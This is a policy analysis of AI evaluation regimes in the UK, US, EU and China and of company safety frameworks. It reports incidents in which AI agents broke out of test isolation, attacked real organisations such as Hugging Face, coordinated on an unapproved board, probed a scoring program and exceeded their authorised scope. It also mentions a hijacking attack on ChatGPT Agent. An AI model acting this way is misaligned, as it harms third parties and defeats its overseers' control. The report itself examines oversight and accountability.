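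OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits both institutes with helping to strengthen its products, including through joint tests of safeguards against biological misuse. The post's most specific example comes from the US institute, CAISI, which found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with a hijacking attack that worked about half the time. This is OpenAI's own account, and the company has an interest in presenting voluntary cooperation as a success.

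The link is harder to establish for the 2026 findings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra has stronger protections because it reached the company's own "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy results by saying that the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the released model had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Neither statement makes clear whether a British finding led to a change. GPT-6.2 Astra had already been on sale for two weeks when the results appeared, and OpenAI alone had decided that the model's safeguards were good enough.

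### From "Safety" to "Security"

The institute had a wider remit when it launched in 2023. It was to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to a loss of control over AI (Jackson, 2025, *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*).

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The institute also got a new team on criminal misuse, which works with the Home Office. Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the institute's staff were scientists,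 not politicians, and were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination".

Kyle had a point, because somebody has to decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable, and that decision is partly political. But scientists can measure the difference without deciding what is acceptable. NIST publishes false match rates for each group and leaves the decision to others.

The renaming seems mainly to have ruled out future work on bias, since it is hard to name an existing project that it ended. No post on the institute's blog has "bias" in its title, before or after February 2025. Kyle promised that the institute's work wouldn't change, which could be true if it had done little on bias before.

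The institute continued to research other social harms. It has since studied how chatbots persuade people, whether they misinform voters, and why they flatter users. It also works to prevent AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

Kyle didn't need Parliament's approval to remove bias from the institute's remit, and a later minister could add it back just as easily. The US commerce secretary similarly narrowed the American institute's tasks four months later.

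Regulators such as the Equality and Human Rights Commission still handle discrimination by AI systems. The commission's budget has been £17.1 million since 2012. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told Parliament this amounts to a 35% cut. The extra £120 million for the UK institute is seven times the commission's yearly budget, though the government may spread it over several years. Other public bodies, such as the National Physical Laboratory with police face recognition, do some of the testing, but none does for discrimination what the institute does for cyberattacks.

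### The Joint Committee's proposal

On 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses of Parliament, published the results of a 14-month inquiry. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* describes the law as "patchy and confused". The committee heard about software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without good cause.

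In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the Joint Committee on Human Rights says that British law mostly applies when somebody uses an AI system, so the user is responsible and the developer can often avoid responsibility. Regulators can't test a system before release or block it if the risk is unacceptable. The committee also points out that the UK institute has no statutory power.

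The committee wants an AI Act that bans some uses and imposes stricter duties on riskier systems. High-risk systems could need approval before release, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). An independent body set up by statute would oversee AI in every sector. It could test new systems before they reached the market and withdraw dangerous ones, as the lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) explain in *AI & Human Rights*. Unlike the institute, it would cover both discrimination and safety.

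The government was due to reply by 14 November. On 17 November, Ludlam and her colleagues were still telling businesses to look out for a response, and none seems to have appeared by early December. According to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*, the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, accuses the government of a wait-and-see approach that means it notices growing risks too late.

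The governing Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its manifesto, according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). In October 2026 Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary", and it is considering rules on reporting serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that his plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or duty for developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

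On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. The institute had just warned him by letter of "significant limitations" in current safety techniques, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. But he only asked companies to be open and offered them the institute's help with evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

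### The argument against a single regulator

At least 13 British regulators deal with AI. When the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned three of them in February, they preferred a body that would coordinate their work to a single regulator for all AI. They argued that AI has many uses, and that a regulator that knows medicine or broadcasting will judge it better in that field. They also said that equality law already covers most discrimination by AI, and that the main thing they lack is money to enforce it. The data protection regulator told the committee that the problems in its field weren't "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026).

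Ludlam and colleagues worry that a central body would apply the same rules to hospitals and law firms. They also note that developers keep updating AI systems, which makes it hard to decide what a regulator has approved. Baroness Chakrabarti, a committee member, compared AI with medicines, which have their own regulator even though they also raise questions of privacy and human rights.

The case for specialist regulators is strong for hiring software or a tool that reads X-rays, but weaker for a frontier model, which doesn't belong to any one sector and may be dangerous before anyone uses it for a particular purpose. Parliament could keep the existing regulators, give them more money, and create a power to test only the most capable models before release. The institute already has the expertise to use such a power, though developers might tell it less if its findings could keep their products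 off the market.

A British law would also have limited reach over companies in California. Parliament could ban them from selling untested models in Britain, but if the White House again asked them to keep new models from British testers, they would have to choose between selling in Britain and complying with the request.

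## Compulsory evaluation in the European Union and China

The European Union already has some of the powers that the British committee wants. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to a general-purpose AI model and fine a developer that refuses. China steps in earlier, at least for chatbots and similar services, which companies can't offer to the public until they have filed a security assessment with the regulator. In both places, companies still do most of the testing themselves.

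### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets separate duties for "high-risk" systems and general-purpose models. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists hiring, education, credit, insurance, law enforcement and biometrics among the high-risk uses. AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a toy or a medical device, also counts as high-risk. The act covers foreign companies if they sell in the EU or if people there use their systems' output.

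Three of the high-risk duties involve some kind of evaluation:

- The developer must examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and correct them.
- Before selling the system, the developer must complete a conformity assessment, which establishes that the system meets the act's requirements on data, documentation, accuracy, human oversight and so on.
- Before using the system, some deployers must write a fundamental-rights impact assessment.

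The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Omnibus, notes that among the stand-alone high-risk uses, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors. Even a developer of biometric systems can assess itself if it follows official standards. A vendor of hiring software therefore checks its own product, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. New York requires an outside auditor for such software but asks for little more than a table of impact ratios, while the EU asks about much more but relies on the vendor's own answers.

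A developer can also decide that its system isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. It must then document its reasoning and enter the system in an EU database, so an official can at least find the claim and ask to see the reasons. In New York, an employer who reaches a similar conclusion doesn't report it to anyone. The Commission wanted to abolish the EU registration requirement, but lawmakers refused and only simplified the form, according to Cooley.

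Testing for racial bias requires data on race, which the Dutch student-grant agency lacked and which European privacy law heavily restricts. The Omnibus allows developers and deployers to process such data to find and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough. They must delete the data afterwards and may not give other parties access to it. The ban on access protects privacy, but it also seems to prevent a company from giving the records to an external auditor. The European Union states explicitly that, outside the high-risk duties, the permission creates no obligation to look for bias.

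The impact assessment requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A benefits office like the Dutch one would have to write an assessment, but an ordinary private employer would not. Deployers must send the results to the national authority that supervises them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, has drafted a template with the EU's fundamental-rights agency and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. The template is a questionnaire for the deployer to fill in (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*), so its value will depend on whether the national authority reads the answers critically.

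### General-purpose models in the EU

All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

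Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the European Commission's list of risks, which includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The last item could include discrimination, which the American and British institutes have left out of their work. There is no sign yet that the Commission has asked a developer about discrimination. The Commission also considers AI agents to be covered by the rules, although the act has no separate category for them.

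The developer does the evaluation first. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says developers of very capable models must also have outside experts test the models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The act requires only an evaluation. The detailed rule on outside experts is in a code of practice, which developers sign voluntarily and which allows exceptions. The developer normally chooses and pays the experts.

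These duties began in August 2025, but for a year the Commission couldn't enforce them, as Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, explains. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to:

- request documents and information
- get access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so
- interview a company's staff
- order a developer to reduce a risk
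- restrict, withdraw or recall a model
- impose fines.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million. The Commission can impose it for withholding access to a model or breaking the safety rules. National authorities can impose fines up to the same maximum for most violations by developers and deployers of high-risk systems. The act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, are for practices it bans, such as social scoring.

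The AI Office has fewer specialists than its powers might suggest. In spring 2026 only 40 of its 140 staff worked on safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reports that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. In September the Commission was still building secure environments in which to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until these are ready, it will find examining a model harder than demanding one. The act also doesn't apply to military AI, as the Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, has pointed out (Agence Europe, *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*).

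### The Commission's first requests

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

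More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. They had published no adequate summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office, according to Mondaq. Developers of some of the most advanced models received a second set of questions, on security, external evaluations and how they monitor models after release.

The Office called its letter a "Simple request for information", which has caused some confusion about whether companies had to answer. When the Office supervises a finished AI system, a company may ignore a simple request, but it can be fined for a misleading answer. Requests about general-purpose models come under a different article of the act, and the Commission can fine a developer for not answering them.

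*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the Office documents voluntarily, and that the Office had found them insufficient. The American and British institutes could only have accepted the documents or asked again. The Commission was concerned about the summer's incidents, in which the two companies' agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models.

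Virkkunen said the Commission put more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, although Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the Commission's approach to October. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, which had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen told ECO that both companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

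The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both in December or January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the replies. By early December it had not fined anyone under these powers or withdrawn a model.

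The companies would have a serious defence, because the act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests in which the agents escaped. The Commission's supporters can cite Article 55, which requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as its use. The supporters' reading seems the better one for a model already on sale, but it is less certain for a model that the developer has never released. If the exemption did apply to unreleased models, it would cover the period when a developer knows least about what its model will do.

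Several advocacy groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, want the Commission to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. In the open letter that Uuk summarises, they also object that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. They are right that a power to demand information is of limited use to an office that can't check it.

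### Why the high-risk duties have to wait

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most systems, the same day as the Commission's new powers. The Omnibus, which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them:

| Type of system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

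The change began with the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed on 19 November. The Commission wanted the duties to start once technical standards were ready, and no later than the new dates. Lawmakers preferred fixed dates, so companies and the public know when the duties will start.

The main reason for the delay was that the standards weren't finished. They are supposed to specify how a developer can show that its data are good enough or its system accurate enough. Many member states had also been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies that the act requires. According to the European Union, keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification.

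The EU's two data protection bodies supported simpler rules but worried about postponing protections while AI was spreading quickly. Civil-rights groups such as European Digital Rights objected more strongly and called the Commission's wider package of digital reforms a rollback of fundamental rights. Part of the Commission's argument is convincing, because a company that assesses itself against a vague requirement will probably conclude that it complies. But a vendor doesn't need a finished standard to compare how its software treats men and women, so lawmakers could have required that comparison on time and postponed the formal assessment.

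The delay may also last longer than the table suggests. A developer that puts a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems for public authorities are an exception, but Cooley gives their deadline as 2 August 2030, a date the original act already contained for older systems. So a welfare office that bought risk-scoring software in 2027 could use it for about three years before the developer had to comply.

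The postponement delays protections against discrimination much more than protections against danger, because hiring, credit and public benefits all fall in the high-risk category, while the duties for frontier models stayed on schedule. The Omnibus also added a ban, mainly protecting women and children, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. Older equality and data protection laws still apply, and the Dutch regulator fined the tax authority under existing law alone.

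### China's test for public generative AI

China's rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of August 2023, apply to services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most chatbots, the company must file a security assessment with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The rules don't cover tools that a company uses only internally.

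A government standards committee set out the details in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (TC260-003), a technical standard published in February 2024. A national standard with the same purpose and a similar approach took effect in November 2025. Both are formally recommendations, but regulators use them to judge the filings. The numbers that follow are from the 2024 text.

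The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information.
- Nine concern discrimination, by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation, health and other traits.
- Five concern commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or revealing trade secrets.
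- Seven concern individual rights, such as privacy and reputation.
- Two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services, such as medical advice.

None of the 31 is about whether a model can help someone break into a computer network or make a pathogen, which is what the American and British institutes mostly test.

The company begins with its training data. Before collecting data from a source, it checks a sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. Later, people examine at least 4,000 random items from the whole training set, and at least 96% of those items must be acceptable. Software checks at least another 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must be acceptable.

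The company then tests the model with questions that it has written or bought:

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions in the sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers acceptable? | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Does the model refuse when it should? | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does the model answer when it should? | At least 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

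The company can do the assessment itself or hire a third party. It sends the assessment report, the test questions and its list of blocked keywords to the regulator's provincial office, which reviews them and passes them to the national office. The regulator can also test the model directly.

### Discrimination and censorship in one score

The Chinese assessment is one of the few compulsory tests that check a chatbot for discriminatory answers before its release. A model would lose points for answers stating that people from a certain province are dishonest or that women can't be engineers. This protects people from offensive or prejudiced text, but the assessment doesn't compare how a model treats different groups, so it wouldn't catch a chatbot that ranks women's job applications lower than men's.

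The discrimination questions also have little weight in the result, and the standard sets no separate pass mark for them. The bank must have at least 50 questions for each of the nine discrimination risks, or 450 of 2,000 (22.5%), so a random sample of 1,000 would include about 225 of them. The model may fail 100 questions in total, so it could give discriminatory answers to 100 of the 225 (44%) and still pass if all its other answers were acceptable.

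Tests for political control use the same questions, samples and pass marks as tests for discrimination, but have a different purpose. A model that refuses to insult an ethnic minority protects people the insult might hurt, while one that refuses to discuss the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 protects the government from criticism. A developer gets credit for filtering out both, so an outsider who saw only the final score couldn't tell how much of it had to do with discrimination.

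The third test prevents a company from simply blocking every sensitive subject. The test's questions must cover China's political system, history, culture and national heroes, as well as sex, age, occupation and health. The questions about health and age guard against a chatbot that won't discuss pregnancy, for example. The model must also answer political questions, and the first test penalises answers that depart too far from the official view.

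### How the Chinese system works in practice

In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration was testing models from start-ups and large companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba. Officials asked a model many questions and examined its answers. An anonymous employee of one company said that its model had failed at first for unclear reasons, and that the company had to consult its peers and guess. The model passed the second time, after months, though one company's experience may not be typical.

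Most serious applicants seem to pass eventually. According to China's regulator, 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. It doesn't publish how many failed or gave up, so outsiders can't calculate a pass rate.

In the US institute's tests, DeepSeek's models tended to repeat Communist Party narratives. This is consistent with political pressure on Chinese developers, though it could partly come from the Chinese text in the training data. The tests are indirect evidence about the standard, because the institute used downloadable models, which may lack the filters of the Chinese public service. Still, the models' weakness against jailbreaks suggests that a company can satisfy the standard without making the underlying model resistant to determined misuse, as might be expected when the pass mark is 90% on ordinary questions.

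### Independence, publication and appeal

Neither system has a tester who is independent of both the company and the government. In the EU, the first assessor is usually the developer, and the AI Office that oversees it is part of the Commission, which also handles trade with the United States. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms, so fining OpenAI would strain diplomatic relations. The conflict of interest is more direct in China, where the regulator that approves chatbots also censors the internet and so has no reason to fail a model for being politically obedient.

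The EU and China publish little about evaluation results. The Cyberspace Administration's lists name approved services and their companies, without scores. The EU will have a public database of high-risk systems, including summaries of public bodies' fundamental-rights assessments, but developers don't have to publish their conformity assessments. The Commission hasn't published its letters to OpenAI and Anthropic or the companies' answers, and most of what outsiders know about this correspondence comes from Virkkunen's speeches and interviews. The UK institute, which can't compel anybody, publishes more about how frontier models behave than either regulator.

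The EU and China differ most in what a company can do about a decision it thinks is wrong. The Commission must give a developer a hearing before it decides on a fine, and the developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. People who believe a company has broken the act can complain to a national authority. Chinese law also lets companies ask for a review of an official decision or sue, at least in principle, but a developer that needs the same regulator to approve its next model has good reason not to. The company in the Financial Times report changed its model and applied again.

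## Company safety policies: what they promise, how they change and whether they hold

Unlike in China, a developer in the United States can offer a chatbot to the public without a regulator's approval, so the rule most likely to delay a dangerous model is one the developer wrote itself. Anthropic published a policy containing such rules in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December. Both have since rewritten their policies.

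### How a safety policy works

A policy of this kind starts with a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model too dangerous to release with ordinary safeguards. The company tests each new model for that ability. If the model has it, the company must add stronger safeguards, and someone inside the company decides whether they are good enough.

In 2025, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help a person with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model that crossed this threshold had to meet two sets of requirements, called the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) standards. One set was meant to prevent misuse, for example by using filters to block questions about biological weapons. The other was meant to prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), because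 a thief could run the model without any filters. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer made the final decision.

Anthropic first applied these standards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model was past the threshold, though it hadn't established this, and applying the standards was a sensible response to that uncertainty.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It is concerned with "severe harm", which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For each risk there are two levels:

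| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| General meaning | The model makes existing ways of causing severe harm easier | The model creates new ways of causing severe harm |
| Example from cybersecurity | It automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help |
| When OpenAI needs safeguards | Before release | During development as well |

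A group of OpenAI employees reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. Senior management can reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, and on 1 September it rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the highest level. Two days later it began to release Astra, limiting the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI can therefore release a model rated Critical, but it has to do more first, and it judges for itself whether it has done enough.

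### What the policies leave out

Neither policy has a threshold for discrimination. Anthropic's is about catastrophic harm, and hiring software that rejects too many women doesn't cause severe harm as OpenAI defines it.

The companies do forbid some discriminatory uses in their terms of service, and they publish some results of bias tests. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, reports that developers admit in their documents that models may show bias despite efforts to reduce it. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies don't require them to delay a model because of a bad result on a bias test, as they may for a biological weapons test.

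### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic would have to stop training or deploying those models.

Even that version was looser than the one before. It took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. The change may have been reasonable, since a dishonest employee with special access is very hard to stop. But outsiders have little reason to rely on the company's other requirements if it can change one days before having to meet it.

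Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation that studies AI governance, sets out the main changes:

- Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when it couldn't put the required safeguards in place.
- It turned some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. One of them is a demanding level of protection against theft, which the research organisation RAND calls Security Level 4.
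- It now publishes Risk Reports, which assess its overall risk and go beyond the documents it issues with each model.
- It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a detailed list of safety goals that don't bind it.

GovAI stresses that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard it already had. The change concerns future models, for which the necessary safeguards may be much harder to build.

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that some of the old commitments made sense only if other companies matched them, and that falling behind less careful rivals would itself be bad for safety. The employee who led the revision defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He had pushed for the change for about a year, and he thought some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the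 impression that it had committed to pause even if other companies did not.

If Anthropic paused for six months because it couldn't protect a new model from thieves, while two rivals carried on, the public would still be exposed to the rivals' models, and Anthropic would have less money and influence with which to make AI safer. This is a serious argument against pausing alone, but each rival can make it too, and if every developer will pause only when the others do, none will pause.

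Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Such leads are unusual among the largest developers. Close competition also puts more pressure on each company to release models early, so the exception removes the promise to pause when it would be most useful.

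OpenAI's framework contains a similar exception. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are better than none, and the public announcement would at least alert governments. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. It could also change the framework. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI, after that summer's break-ins, had said it would rewrite its safety rules.

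### Checks on the new policy

Anthropic has added some checks since February. According to Anthropic, version 3.2 of its policy, from 29 April, gives new powers to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board. The trust can request an external review of a Risk Report and receives regular briefings. Anthropic still selects the reviewer, though the trust must approve the choice, and presumably pays. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4.

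The roadmap is a useful public record, but Anthropic itself judges whether it has met the goals. In February it set the goal of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people to report such weaknesses. The deadline was 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* declares the goal complete on 6 October 2026. The company had built an automated system and compared it with bounties for biological weapons filters that ran between April and September, although the goal also covered chemical weapons.

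This is more than most companies disclose. An outsider can see the original target, the deadline and the method. They can also notice the difference between the goal and the comparison, but they can't repeat the test.

Anthropic has also set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 for a policy framework on the pace of AI development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company now thinks rules on releasing dangerous models may not be enough without rules on the pace of research. Its old pledge to pause addressed a similar problem, but the framework need not include such a pledge.

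State law has made the policies somewhat less voluntary. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer makes a material change, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law makes it harder for developers to break their commitments quietly, but they can still weaken those commitments if they disclose the change.

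### Do companies do what they promised?

The best-known attempt to measure this covers an older set of promises, the voluntary commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made to the White House in July 2023. Nine others joined later. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release, share information about risks, protect model weights, report what their models could and couldn't do, and research harmful bias.

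*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed rubric to score the 16 companies on public evidence that they kept the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

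A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent security could get one by not disclosing it. Companies have good reasons not to publish every detail of how they protect a valuable file, but disclosing that an outside firm tested their defences wouldn't help a thief. The low scores are strong evidence that the public couldn't check whether companies kept their promises, though only weak evidence that companies broke them.

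The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against dangerous AI, rates companies more broadly. For the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, a panel of independent experts graded eight developers on their risk assessment, safety policies, information sharing and other matters. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) got a D or D-. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems more capable than people.

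The grades reflect judgements about what a good policy would contain as well as how far companies adhere to their own. They also predate Anthropic's version 3.0 and the incidents of 2026. The institute isn't neutral either. In November 2026 it and its president, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). But the institute gave Anthropic the joint highest grade, which suggests it doesn't simply mark down companies it opposes.

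Both projects rely largely on documents, but a company can have a good written policy without enough people to carry it out. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) finds that developers' incentives mainly favour better performance over security against misuse, which is a reason to look beyond the documents.

### Agents that broke into real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems. It had meant to isolate the agents from the outside world, but between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

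METR, the research organisation that was due to review the UK institute's accident, also investigated this one. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI hadn't approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

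On 30 July Anthropic also disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

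The safety policies did little to prevent any of this. They mostly govern what a company must do before it releases a model, and these models did harm while the companies were still testing them. In OpenAI's framework, safeguards during development become compulsory only at the Critical level, and OpenAI put no model at that level until September. Cyber tests are also risky. To find out whether a model is dangerous, the company has to let it attack something, often with some safeguards switched off, and a mistake in the set-up can lead the model to attack a real target instead of a practice one.

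### What the companies held back

The incidents did make both companies slow down:

- On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, and it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls.
- On 18 August, it announced that it had paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).
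- By the end of August, Anthropic had halted cyber evaluations by outside groups and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.
- In late September, OpenAI paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Press Trust of India traces this to an agent that got around internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press connects it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.
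- On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' summary, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI's decision to give up its planned release of GPT-6.1 is the best evidence that a company's internal tests can stop a product. It acted on a result that outsiders wouldn't otherwise have known about, while its rivals were releasing new models. It also had commercial reasons. Few customers want an agent that attacks systems it has no permission to access, and OpenAI was already facing questions from a Senate inquiry and the Federal Trade Commission.

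By mid-November, about seven weeks after the report that it had shelved GPT-6.1, OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra. It may have fixed the problem in that time, but no outside body had to confirm this.

Most of these steps also came after an accident. Astra is a partial exception, because OpenAI tightened its controls before establishing that the model was at the Critical level, which is how such a policy is supposed to work.

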